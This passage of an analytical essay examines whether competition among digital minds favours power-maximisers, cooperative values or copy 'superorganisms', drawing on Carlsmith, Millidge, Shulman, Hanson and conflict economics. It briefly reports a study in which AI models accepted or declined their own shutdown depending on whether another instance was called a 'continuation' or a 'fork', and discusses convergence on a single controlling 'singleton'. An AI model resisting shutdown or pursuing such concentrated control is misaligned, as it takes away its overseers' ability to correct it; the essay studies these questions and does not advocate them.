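Some competition leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would. In an arms race, both sides would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Hanson's race can work the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that two colonisers each burn 90% of every galaxy they reach to keep up with each other, leaving 10% for whatever they want. If both slowed down, they might each burn only 20% and still divide the frontier as before, which would give each of them eight times as much to use. Since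 nobody wants the waste, Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that advanced civilisations will agree to avoid it, provided they can make commitments that hold.

If one of the two colonisers is instead a power-maximiser, an agent that values growth and control of resources for their own sake, a mutual slowdown offers it nothing. It has no use for the unburned 80% and would rather reach the next galaxy sooner. The other coloniser must either burn resources it wanted to keep or lose the frontier. It could perhaps offer territory in exchange for a slowdown, but it would have to give something up for every concession. ForeCast records Carlsmith's more cautious version of the point, that those who want to use the resources are in the worst bargaining position.

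If all the members of a peaceful order with many centres of power dislike the waste, better treaties may be enough. But if some of them like what the others call waste, a treaty can't give both sides what they want, however well the members enforce it.

### When copying a rival's strategy fails

A natural reply to worries about power-maximisers is that an agent with good values could do whatever its most ruthless competitor does until it is safe, then use what it has gained for the things it cares about. Assadi traces an early form of this idea to Shulman in 2012. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, named it the strategy-stealing assumption in a 2019 essay. He borrowed the term from the mathematics of games. In some games, the first player can never be at a disadvantage, because they could use any winning strategy the second player had. The assumption implies that a group with 99% of the world's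 resources should be able to keep about 99% of the influence.

The standard example sets a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, against a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources first, so they can behave identically until the last step, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. In an example from ForeCast's interviewer, people who want to garden and play cricket compete with an industrial swarm that wants only to grow. The swarm overruns them if they start gardening at once, but they might eventually get their gardens if they first build factories as fast as the swarm does and secure some territory.

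Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. In each of the cases he lists, an agent's values make the winning strategy more expensive for it than for its rival:

| What the agent cares about | What a rival gains by not caring |
|---|---|
| Having resources left to use | It can burn them for speed or weapons |
| Not lying, cheating or stealing | It can use any tactic that works |
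| Avoiding suffering and tyranny | It can exploit its workers if that is more efficient |
| Protecting someone fragile, such as biological humans | It has no weak point to defend |
| Having successors that share its values | It saves the cost of checking them |
| Values that are hard to persuade others to adopt | It wins converts more easily |
| Thinking before it acts | It moves first, even if it later regrets the result |

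The third row undermines a common source of optimism, the belief that freedom is efficient because liberal societies have done well in competition with dictatorships. Carlsmith answers that a century or two is a small sample of all possible political systems. Nobody has tried methods of government that no human state could run, such as editing workers to enjoy exploitation.

The burden of checking successors is probably the most widespread, because every lineage that improves itself has to design them. Suppose one lineage tests each new version carefully to make sure its values haven't changed, while another releases new versions untested and so grows 1% faster per cycle. Even if it started out tiny, the careless lineage would eventually outnumber the careful one. But if successors differ too much from their parents, they may lose the trait that made the lineage grow. Selection would therefore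 favour an intermediate amount of care, which would still let the winners' values drift.

Carlsmith admits that his argument is helped by letting him choose the rival from all possible value systems, since it would be surprising if none of them had an edge over good values. Real competition might never produce that rival. He also doesn't think competitiveness is a single scale. A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. An order could survive for a long time because nobody in it was both a pure power-maximiser and good at gaining power. Over millions of years, though, that luck is less likely to hold, especially if minds that come to value power for its own sake do slightly better than those that want it only as a means.

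His remedy is to stop the most dangerous value systems from arising, or from growing powerful enough to win. This could mean limits on reproduction, military growth, technology or the settlement of space. He finds such controls frightening, partly because real controllers may be incompetent or tyrannical, and partly because a society without competition can stagnate. He told ForeCast that he regretted calling power-maximisers "locusts". The word suggests an enemy to exterminate, and he would like any grand bargain to include as many of them as possible.

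### Whether power-maximisers would make a bleak world

Carlsmith thinks that a world won by power-maximisers would probably be run by intelligent agents rather than overrun by a mindless swarm spreading across the galaxies. Locusts and cancers do badly in the long run, because locusts eat their own food supply and a cancer dies with its host. A successful power-maximiser would have to build spaceships and keep solving new problems, so it would presumably be superintelligent and go on learning.

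Whether anything else of value would survive depends on how closely it is tied to power. Carlsmith regards consciousness as the most open case, since any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure. He also doubts that efficient machines would be beautiful, and gives missiles as an example of ones that aren't. Cooperation might be useful enough to persist, but kindness to the weak is harder to explain by its usefulness. The world might be varied if competitors kept adapting to each other, as organisms do in an ecosystem. But it would still have wars, so it would not be a non-violent order even if its inhabitants led rich lives.

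Superintelligence would not guarantee good behaviour either, even if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover. Carlsmith imagines a branch of mathematics in which false beliefs made minds more powerful. Selection usually favours getting mathematics right, but strong enough selection for power would produce minds that got that branch wrong. Competition could similarly favour minds that knew what was good but cared a little less about it with each generation.

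Carlsmith uses a story about three fish to answer people who trust competition because it produced humans and human values. A small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still have every reason not to create a big fish. Carlsmith is equally cautious about treating markets as evidence that competition is good. Markets weight people's wishes by wealth, and they work as well as they do because laws keep violence out. Digital minds would need a substitute for those laws before they could expect the same benefits.

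### Competition as a source of cooperation

Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account at the second workshop in December 2025. He argued that competition can produce values humans would recognise, because it has already done so at least once.

Millidge began with plankton. A great many species coexist in an ocean that seems to offer few separate niches, where one might expect a single best species to have driven out the rest. He gave several reasons. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns, and energy used for one is unavailable for another, so species specialise. Each new species also creates opportunities for others. Most importantly, when a species becomes common, others gain more by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. He compared this to a coalition that forms against a would-be conqueror.

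Millidge thinks human values came out of the same kind of struggle. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection keeps such a group together, and anger makes its members punish cheats. Even envy helps, by making them resist anyone becoming too powerful to restrain. Societies later turned these drives into abstract ideals such as honour and justice. He sees liberalism as a social technique that lets people who disagree work together without fighting, and he thinks societies of AIs might invent something similar.

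He listed the conditions this argument depends on. The agents need roughly equal power and something to gain from dealing with one another. They must meet again, and be able to communicate, remember who cheated and punish cheats. They must also lack the computing power to work out the best move in every situation, because a value such as "do not steal" is a rule of thumb that saves calculation.

A standard model in game theory, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows how repeated meetings and equal power work together. Two minds each earn 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. A mind that cheats a cooperator earns 5, and its victim earns nothing. Suppose that a mind which cheats once can never find a cooperative partner again. It gains 2 immediately and then loses 2 in every later round. If *δ* is the chance that there will be another round, cooperation pays as long as

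*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

Digital minds that live indefinitely and forget nothing should pass this test easily. But suppose one of the two grows so strong that it earns 3.5 a round even when nobody cooperates with it. That is more than the 3 it gets from cooperating, so no value of *δ* makes cooperation worthwhile for it.

Millidge pointed out that a mind can be stronger than any other single mind without being stronger than all of them combined. Surpassing all the others combined is much harder, and until a mind does so, coalitions can still enforce cooperation. But he also thought minds might cooperate so closely that they merged and everything converged on a singleton, from which he saw no way back. In the two-state model, this would be a peaceful route to an absorbing state.

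He also saw that digital minds might cooperate without having anything like human values. If they could read each other's thoughts, nobody would need to be trustworthy. With enough computing power, they could calculate the best moment to betray each partner, and might always conclude that they should never do it. The result would look like a civilisation, but its members would have no values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

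Given this concession, the most serious objection to his argument is that clever agents don't need affection or curiosity to get the benefits of cooperating and exploring, since they can work out when each is useful. Evolution gave humans these drives partly because early humans couldn't do that calculation. A mind that cooperates only for gain will leave as soon as the gain disappears, even when a friend who cares about someone for their own sake would stay loyal.

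Digital minds may also have less need to cooperate than humans do, because a human who wants help has to win over another person, while a digital mind with spare hardware can copy itself. The values that emerge from cooperation may extend only to those with something to offer. Humans cooperate widely and still keep billions of animals in factory farms. Corporations, too, have reputations and keep contracts, yet hardly anyone would think a world inhabited only by corporations was good.

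These objections weaken the case for good values more than the case for peace. A society can be non-violent even if its members refrain from attacking each other only out of self-interest. That kind of peace lasts as long as Millidge's conditions hold. Roughly equal power seems the most fragile of these conditions, since even a small difference in growth rates will eventually produce a large difference in size.

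### Competition between states

A state that spends less on its population's comfort can spend more on its army, so competition between states may reduce the welfare of the people or minds inside them. MacInnes and Patell disagreed about this at the July 2025 workshop. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that MacInnes warned of this effect and cited historical parallels. Patell reached a more reassuring result for cases such as a contest between only two states, using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population.

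The two claims are compatible, since MacInnes's requires only that competition sometimes erodes welfare, and Patell's only that it sometimes doesn't. For a society with many centres of power, the important question is whether Patell's result extends beyond two states, and it may not. Suppose that each state has a 95% chance of resisting the temptation to cut welfare for military gain in a given generation, and that one defector is enough to force the others to follow. The chance that every state holds out is then about 90% (0.95²) with two states, but about 36% (0.95²⁰) with twenty. This illustration is not Patell's model, and it ignores the possibility that the other nineteen states could punish a defector. If they can't, having more centres of power protects against a single tyrant but makes a race to the bottom more likely.

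### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi offers a way to estimate how likely competition is to decide the future. He calls a future evolutionary if competition drives it in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future doesn't have to be bad, but it must differ significantly and persistently from what the world's dominant actors would have brought about if they could have chosen beforehand. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as a choice if those actors could have agreed to it, and so does competition that somebody sets up on purpose, such as an election.

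Assadi's main historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had decided on it.

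Modern countries do seem able to choose policies that competition doesn't favour. For example, many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. He suggests that selection hasn't had time to weed out such choices, because technology changes what is advantageous before the best-adapted institutions can spread. If technological progress eventually slows, selection may have time to do so.

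He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** An authority with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. It would also have to last. Assadi notes that even a million years of world government would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth stops supporting life.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent actors could restrain themselves by agreement. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They did the monitoring and enforcement themselves.
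- **Strong defensive advantage.** If holding territory is much easier than taking it, a society can ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farming peoples couldn't reach them until ships improved.

Assadi finds it hard to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided if all three were absent. Anyone who agrees can work out the lowest probability they should give it:

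P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

It is a lower bound because having one of the conditions makes choice possible without ensuring it. A world government might simply decline to interfere. Assadi doesn't supply probabilities, so the numbers below are purely illustrative:

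| View | No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Optimistic throughout | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Doubtful about cooperation | 80% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| World government ruled out | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

To get below 1%, one has to be confident about at least some of the conditions. The probabilities also depend on one another. If the world fails to form a government because its members can't trust each other, they will probably struggle to make treaties too, so the second figure should rise. Assadi adds that the result holds only if humanity survives and keeps AI under control until then. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the bound of 12.5% falls to 10%.

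The calculation depends on the premise that unrestrained competition leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen, which Millidge's argument casts doubt on. If such competition had a 40% chance of producing a world that its earlier inhabitants would have been content to choose, the bound would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%. Few people have tried to estimate that chance, and the history of agriculture suggests it could be much lower than 40%.

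The last row of the table describes many peaceful centres with no common authority above them. Hoping for that outcome means giving up the first of Assadi's safeguards and relying on the other two. Both suit a world with many centres, but neither automatically controls what happens inside each one. A strong defence can keep invaders out of a territory while hard workers within it multiply faster than everyone else. The same can happen under a treaty unless it also covers copying.

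Even if a hundred centres stayed independent and never fought, minds that care only about work could take over each of them from within. With a growth advantage of 0.1% per daily cycle, they would go from one in a million to half of every centre's population within 38 years. Assadi points out that a later chance to stop competing may come too late, because competition will already have shaped the minds who then choose the future. Those minds may also see less reason to keep the peace. If the original members kept it because they cared about their neighbours, the order could break down once that concern had gone. The order would be safer if keeping the peace also benefited members who wanted only to grow.

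## Groups of identical copies that act as one

An employer that could delete copies of a digital mind as freely as it made them would get far more work out of the same hardware, but even a mind that works every waking hour may want to go on existing. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would therefore favour superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. If he is right, the competitors in the long run would be a few enormous groups, each about as united as an ant colony.

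### Shulman's argument

People work much better at some times than at others, because they get tired, bored and distracted. An employer could save an upload's state regularly and find the moment when it was working best. The employer would then start a new copy from that moment for each short task and delete it when the task was done. For a longer job, a copy could first learn what the job required, and the employer would save its state again and start new copies from there for the remaining pieces. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. Uploads that cared about their own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would accept being deleted.

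Being able to delete copies freely also makes it easier to experiment. A group could train a million copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could test software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery in the same way. Most of these changes would damage the mind, but a few might improve it. The gains would accumulate from one generation to the next. Some discoveries would work only on the upload they were tested on, so rivals couldn't use them.

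The same methods could produce loyalty. The group could run copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and could also inspect their software directly. Every later copy would start with the motives the group had examined. Experience might change those motives, so each copy would agree to deletion after a limited time, and a fresh copy would take its place. A billion officials or soldiers could then have the same loyalties year after year.

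Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept being deleted if other copies of them survived. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. Someone who agrees might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening out. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman points out that the survey covered only a person's successors, whereas a copy facing deletion leaves behind siblings. But a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her could carry on her projects. And an upload that makes two copies and cares equally about both has a reason to make them care equally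 about each other.

Competition would then spread these groups. Once wages have fallen to the cost of running a mind, even a modest productivity advantage lets a superorganism outbid everyone else for hardware, and self-concerned uploads that live on wages can't afford to run. Superorganisms would also be better at profiting from their own inventions. An ordinary upload with a valuable improvement might sell pirated copies of itself, but a superorganism's members wouldn't need legal enforcement to stop them from doing so, because they want the group to profit.

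A government could ban all this within its borders. But Shulman thinks an economy of uploads might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon outweigh all those that didn't. The others would have to repeal their bans or risk defeat. He concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled selection. His Oxford talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to any software that can do human work and be copied cheaply.

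### A war that kills nine in ten

In his military argument, Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the attackers are self-concerned individuals, each faces a 90% chance of death, so they have strong reason not to strike. If they are a superorganism, the survivors have the same aims as the dead, whom they can replace as they use the spoils of war to build new hardware. Shulman writes that, for a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement.

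An attacker reduced to a tenth of its original size would need about 3.3 doublings to return to full size. If its hardware doubled every three weeks, that would take about ten weeks.

The case depends on the losses being certain but partial. A person who cares only about her own survival sees little difference between a war that is sure to kill 90% of her people and a war with a 90% chance of killing them all. A superorganism would much prefer the first, because it can recover from losing most of its members but not from losing every copy. It would be reckless with its members' lives but might still be careful with its own existence. Rivals could perhaps deter it by threatening its archive of saved minds or the hardware it needed to regrow. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that uploads need not fear death but would still fear war's destruction.

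Some of the danger would exist without superorganisms. If ordinary uploads had safe backups and counted being restored as surviving, nine in ten of them could die in a war and lose only what they had experienced since their last save. However, their government might not have enough hardware left to restore them all, and each would want its own backup restored, whereas a superorganism wouldn't mind which of its copies came back.

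### When sacrifice spreads

Biologists have a formula for when natural selection favours self-sacrifice, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A tendency to help others at one's own expense spreads if

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of descendants the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely related they are. Relatedness is measured against the rest of the population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common version:

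*r* = (*Q* − *Q̄*)/(1 − *Q̄*)

*Q* is the chance that helper and recipient carry the same version of the gene behind the behaviour, and *Q̄* is that chance for two random members of the population. For exact copies *Q* is 1, so *r* is also 1, no matter how common their lineage is. Selection then favours altruism whenever it helps the recipient more than it harms the helper, as *The Meaning of Death*, a study of parasites that kill themselves, notes for infections by a single clone.

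Suppose a mind gives up hardware that would have run ten more copies of itself, and another mind uses it to run eleven. If the two minds are exact copies, selection favours the sacrifice. If they were only as related as human siblings, whose relatedness (*r*) is about a half, the second mind would have to run more than twenty. Even between exact copies, selection would not favour giving up ten copies to gain nine. If one lineage makes up the whole population, the formula for *r* becomes zero divided by zero, because there are no differences for selection to act on.

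Hamilton's rule also works outside biology. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found that the rule accurately predicted when altruism would evolve among robots, even though their artificial genes broke several assumptions biologists usually make when applying it.

Once copies of a digital mind have lived apart, it is hard to decide what *r* refers to. *Sperm Sociality* stresses that relatedness has to be measured at the genes that drive the behaviour, and that overall similarity is only a stand-in. For uploads, the counterpart of those genes is the willingness to sacrifice and the aims it serves. Two copies that have spent a year in different jobs may still share almost all their memories, but if one has come to value its own survival or taken up another cause, helping it no longer serves the group, even though their ancestry would still give an *r* of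 1. If *r* measured at the relevant values had fallen to 0.8, giving up ten copies so that the other could run eleven would bring a gain of only 8.8 for a loss of ten, and selection would oppose it. A mind's aims can also change several times in one life, unlike an animal's genes.

Minds with no common ancestor can also share aims. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the general form of Hamilton's rule covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which relatedness (*r*) is above zero for reasons other than kinship. In the classic example, carriers of a gene recognise one another by a visible sign, such as a green beard, and help each other. Digital minds that could inspect each other's software might do something similar, and a superorganism could then recruit members from outside its lineage.

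Hamilton's rule describes which tendencies spread over generations, but it doesn't predict whether a particular mind will agree to die for a copy. Tests of present AI systems suggest that this can depend on a single word. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put models in a fictional world where they earned credits to pay for their own upkeep and shut down if they ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown in return for 10,000 extra credits for another instance if the prompt called that instance its "continuation", but almost never if an otherwise identical description called it a "fork". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 let itself be shut down for nearly any other model, whether or not that model was a copy.

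Perrault and Wilder warn that these dispositions change with the framing and may not carry over to other settings, so the results are weak evidence about distant successors. Their analysis of motives is more useful. An agent that cares about its group for its own sake should keep helping a copy even when their interests diverge, while an agent that helps copies because they share its goals should stop. Shulman's schedule of deletion and replacement would work with either kind of agent, as long as it replaced copies before they diverged.

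### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts the copying and deletion. His book *The Age of Em* predicts that short-lived copies called "spurs" will do most of the work, and that uploads will think of a spur's end as something they choose not to remember. But he disputes that copying and deletion would produce huge groups with a single set of values.

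Hanson's general objection is that evolution and human institutions rarely integrate values on a large scale. The parts of one brain share values more fully than the members of a family or species do, and a firm's members share them more fully than a nation's. Coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but agents can often coordinate without wanting the same things, and wanting exactly the same things doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate well. Hanson suspects Shulman of picturing values as a small file that every part of a large mind can easily store. If values are bound up with the rest of a mind, parts that adapt to different circumstances will come to want different things, and finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources. Even if more sharing of values were worthwhile, he says, that would only imply groups somewhat larger than today's.

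He also thinks relying on a single template would have disadvantages. The upload that is best on average across all jobs may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Copies that learn different things can't easily be combined into one mind that knows them all, so a group that keeps returning to one template loses much of what its members learn. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from the task. Evolution has also already made humans good at belonging to loyal teams, and making their minds more loyal still might make them less agile.

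Lastly, Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade can deliver most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. For example, farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land starved, and more efficient farmers displaced others, without anyone being devoted to a common cause. An upload could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its running costs. Accepting these terms peacefully requires much less than selfless loyalty. A group of copies would need property rights anyway to stop outsiders from robbing or enslaving its members, and applying the same law inside the group would cost little more.

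He conceded in a note added the same day that it would be efficient to train one upload intensively for a range of tasks and then copy it, and that the copies would coordinate a bit better because they share values. But he saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

Hanson's historical evidence comes from people whom nobody could copy or inspect. Digital copies begin with identical values, so we can learn little from the record of families and nations about how united they would be at first, though rather more about what happens when their circumstances differ. His point about templates applies to the strictest version of Shulman's scheme, which uses one template for everything. But Shulman allows new snapshots after a copy has learned a task, and a superorganism could keep thousands of specialised templates if it could ensure that each was loyal. *From AGI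 to ASI* (2026) describes the same tension for AI in general. A collective might consist of copies of one base agent with closely coordinated goals, but specialising may make AI more efficient, and specialists then need other ways to cooperate.

The contract argument assumes that a copy will still accept at the end of its life what it agreed to at the start. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, calls the ending of copies a huge potential source of conflict, though it adds that copies with so little energy and computing time could hardly rebel. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why uploads wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. If employers can find such people, they will easily get copies willing to be deleted, which supports Shulman's argument.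 It also supports Hanson's, because such minds would honour almost any contract and might be devoted to an employer rather than to their own copies.

Contracts also need someone to enforce them. Within a country, a court could do this, but Shulman's two armed powers have no court above them. In his post, Hanson answers that part of the argument only by doubting how much shared values add to coordination in war.

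### Minds that join

Some of what Hanson considers difficult would become easier if minds could merge. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider connecting two brains so closely that each can consciously access whatever the other knows. They suggest that for uploads on the same computer, linking a neuron in one mind to a neuron in another might be no different in principle from linking two neurons in the same mind. The minds could exchange information occasionally or connect so completely that only one mind remained. An economist joined to a physicist could notice connections between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about.

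Merging would also deal with two problems of large groups, which are that members are tempted to let others do the work and that allies can't be sure of each other's commitment. Fully merged minds have the same desires, and Sotala and Valpola see no risk that one will betray the other. Minds with different aims might even merge as a kind of trade, with the new mind pursuing both sets of aims. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could merge fairly easily with one devoted to Sweden's, because the two goals seldom conflict, but it would have to think harder about merging with one devoted to Uganda's.

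Minds might refuse to merge for several reasons. Many would want to keep their identity or their secrets. Two communists might merge and then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also deliberately build a flawed mind to join a group and damage it. This danger may do more than the other reasons to keep rival groups from merging, because a group can't fully understand a mind before letting it in.

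Selection could make reluctance to join minds less common. Sotala and Valpola imagine an upload that is a tenth of a percent better at its job than the next best and willing to be copied without limit. Every employer might choose it, giving it millions of times as many copies as its nearest rival. If joining minds gave a similar advantage, minds indifferent to their own identity could come to dominate. At the extreme, the groups would have traded or stolen almost all of each other's knowledge and would differ only in their ultimate goals. Sotala and Valpola think groups with general goals would then do better than those with specific ones, so a group that wanted only to replicate would have a definite advantage over one committed to protecting a particular landmark.

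### Fewer and larger centres

Superorganisms would change what counts as a centre of power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, proposes counting AI agents by their coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that standard, a billion copies with the same aims and information are one agent. These copies might hold office in fifty formally independent governments, and the world would then have many centres of power on paper while a single agent made the decisions in all fifty.

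Hanson's own forecast is partly similar. He calls all the copies of one human a clan, and expects uploads to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. In *The Age of Em* most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and he told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that most uploads would be copies of the best few hundred humans. The book's chapter *Variations* adds that the top few clans would slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital. He expects nepotism to be a worse problem than in human families, and thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities.

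Power can be concentrated even when there are many clans. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each competitor's share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. The result is the number of equal competitors that would give the same concentration. For 1,000 equal clans, it is 1,000. If one clan grows to 20% and the other 999 split the rest equally, it falls to about 25, even though there are still 1,000 clans.

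The members of a superorganism would have little to fight over. If violence means acting against a mind's will, deleting a willing copy is not violence. But if a group deletes a billion copies a day and one in a million changes its mind, the group kills a thousand minds a day against their will, on hardware that outsiders cannot inspect. Shulman points out that a government could also run one identical, loyal observer for every other resident. It could use these observers to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

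Relations between the groups could be more dangerous, because there would be fewer of them, each would have more to gain from a rival's defeat, and casualties alone wouldn't deter them. Shulman also thinks they could cooperate through joint inspection teams, which might eventually bind them into a singleton. If each clan instead had copies living in several rival cities, an attack on one city would often kill copies of the attackers. That would discourage war only if copies cared more about each other than about their cities.

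Uniform groups would also run the risk that Lo and Zhao found in lineages whose members all behave alike. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that such a lineage can't hedge by keeping a mixture of behaviours. In an invented example, a bold action doubles the number of members who take it in nine generations out of ten and destroys 99% of them in the tenth, while a cautious action gives 20% growth in normal generations and none in the bad one. A lineage that is always bold or always cautious grows by about 18% a generation in the long run, while one that always keeps half its members bold and half cautious grows by about 43%. A superorganism could order half its copies to be cautious, since shared aims don't require identical behaviour. But it would have to see the need, and copies of one mind are likely to have the same blind spots.

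### What would decide between them

Shulman and Hanson disagree mainly about things that nobody has measured, such as how hard it is to keep copies loyal while they learn. If a copy can master a job in a month and its values stay stable for a year, the group can train it, test it, save it and use the snapshot many times. But the group can no longer take a diplomat's loyalty for granted if she needs ten years to become competent and her values shift within one, and it has to rely on her anyway.

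How many times the group can copy a template matters just as much. Suppose it takes 1,000 days of work to establish that a newly trained mind is loyal. That comes to a thousandth of a day per copy if the group makes a million copies, but 100 days per copy if it makes ten, in which case an ordinary contract would probably take less work. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for armies, police forces and mass-market jobs, and Hanson's for work that needs many different specialists. A society could well contain both, with large copy groups controlling the weapons and a varied economy around them, which would worry anyone hoping for many centres of power.

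It remains uncertain whether knowledge can be transferred between minds without also transferring values, which Sotala and Valpola list as an open question. If it can, a superorganism could pool what its specialists learn and keep them all loyal, and Hanson's objection about templates would be much weaker. If transferring skills always transfers values too, large groups will have to choose between staying united and staying inventive. Researchers could start to test this on current AI systems by giving copies of one model different long-running jobs, then measuring how far their choices diverge and whether transferring a skill from one copy to another also transfers the change in values.

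## When attack pays more than trade

Groups of digital minds with different aims can live in peace if each does better by producing and trading than by taking what the others have. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compares the choice to a race, which a runner can win by going faster or by tripping an opponent. He was one of a few economists who modelled when a group gains more by attacking others than by producing and trading. These models don't depend on bodies or human nature, so they can describe software as well as people if their parameters are set to fit software.

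### How decisive force is

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regards it as a fragile kind of order rather than as chaos. Each participant divides its effort between producing with the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or take more. If A puts an amount of force *a* into the contest and B puts in *b*, A's share of what they contest is

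*a*^*m*/(*a*^*m* + *b*^*m*)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive superior force is. Extra force gains little when *m* is small, but the side with a modest lead takes nearly everything when *m* is large.

In Hirshleifer's model, anarchy lasts only if incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive and *m* is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns. Otherwise it may give way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to what he calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory. Fish in the open sea live like this because their food moves about too much to be worth defending. Digital minds that couldn't secure any machine might live similarly, moving between whatever idle machines they found.

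A simplified version of Hirshleifer's model shows why *m* matters so much. If both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on force and redivide everything after each round, a lead of *x* to 1 becomes a lead of *x*^*m* to 1 after one round. Over many rounds, leads shrink if *m* is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share taken with twice the force | A 2-to-1 lead after three rounds | Effort that two equal rivals put into fighting | Effort that ten equal rivals put into fighting |
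|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.09 to 1 | 33% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 2 to 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 89% | 134 million to 1 | 75% | 96% |

The last two columns describe a harsh case in which all the rivals contest everything that any of them produces. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, treat this as one of the two basic models in the field. If output is proportional to productive effort, each of *n* equal rivals ends up putting this fraction of its effort into fighting:

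*m*(*n* − 1)/(1 + *m*(*n* − 1))

The fraction of resources spent on arming rises with the number of rivals, because when one rival arms instead of producing, most of the lost output would have gone to the others. This makes peace harder to keep in a society with many centres of power, unless most of what each centre produces is safe from the others. It also makes Hirshleifer's condition about incomes harder to meet. If Hanson is right that competition pushes wages down to the cost of running a mind, digital minds would have little income to spare for an arms race.

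Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that conflict tends to be less severe when individuals form groups than when each fights alone. But as long as managing conflict inside a group takes resources, a single group of everyone is generally inefficient, so several centres of power could remain.

A low *m* discourages the strong from attacking, but it can give the weak a reason to attack. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) applies the same formula for the chance of winning to fights in which the winner takes both sides' resources. Suppose that a contender with 1 unit fights one with 2, and both commit everything. At *m* = 0.5, the weaker side has a 41% chance of winning all 3 units, so it can expect 1.24 units on average, which is more than it started with, and the stronger side loses on average. At *m* = 3, the weaker side can expect only 0.33 units, so the stronger side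 gains by attacking. At either value of *m*, neither side gains on average if the fight destroys more than a quarter of the resources.

An advantage for the defender also helps, though less when force is more decisive (a higher *m*). Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that multiplies the defender's term by a number *φ* and the attacker's by 1 − *φ*. With *φ* = 0.75, a defender wins 75% of the time against an equal attacker. Against an attacker with twice its force, the defender wins 60% of the time if *m* is 1 but only 27% if *m* is 3.

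### Why a bargain can fail

War damages both sides, so two rational powers ought to be able to agree on roughly the division a war would produce instead of fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway.

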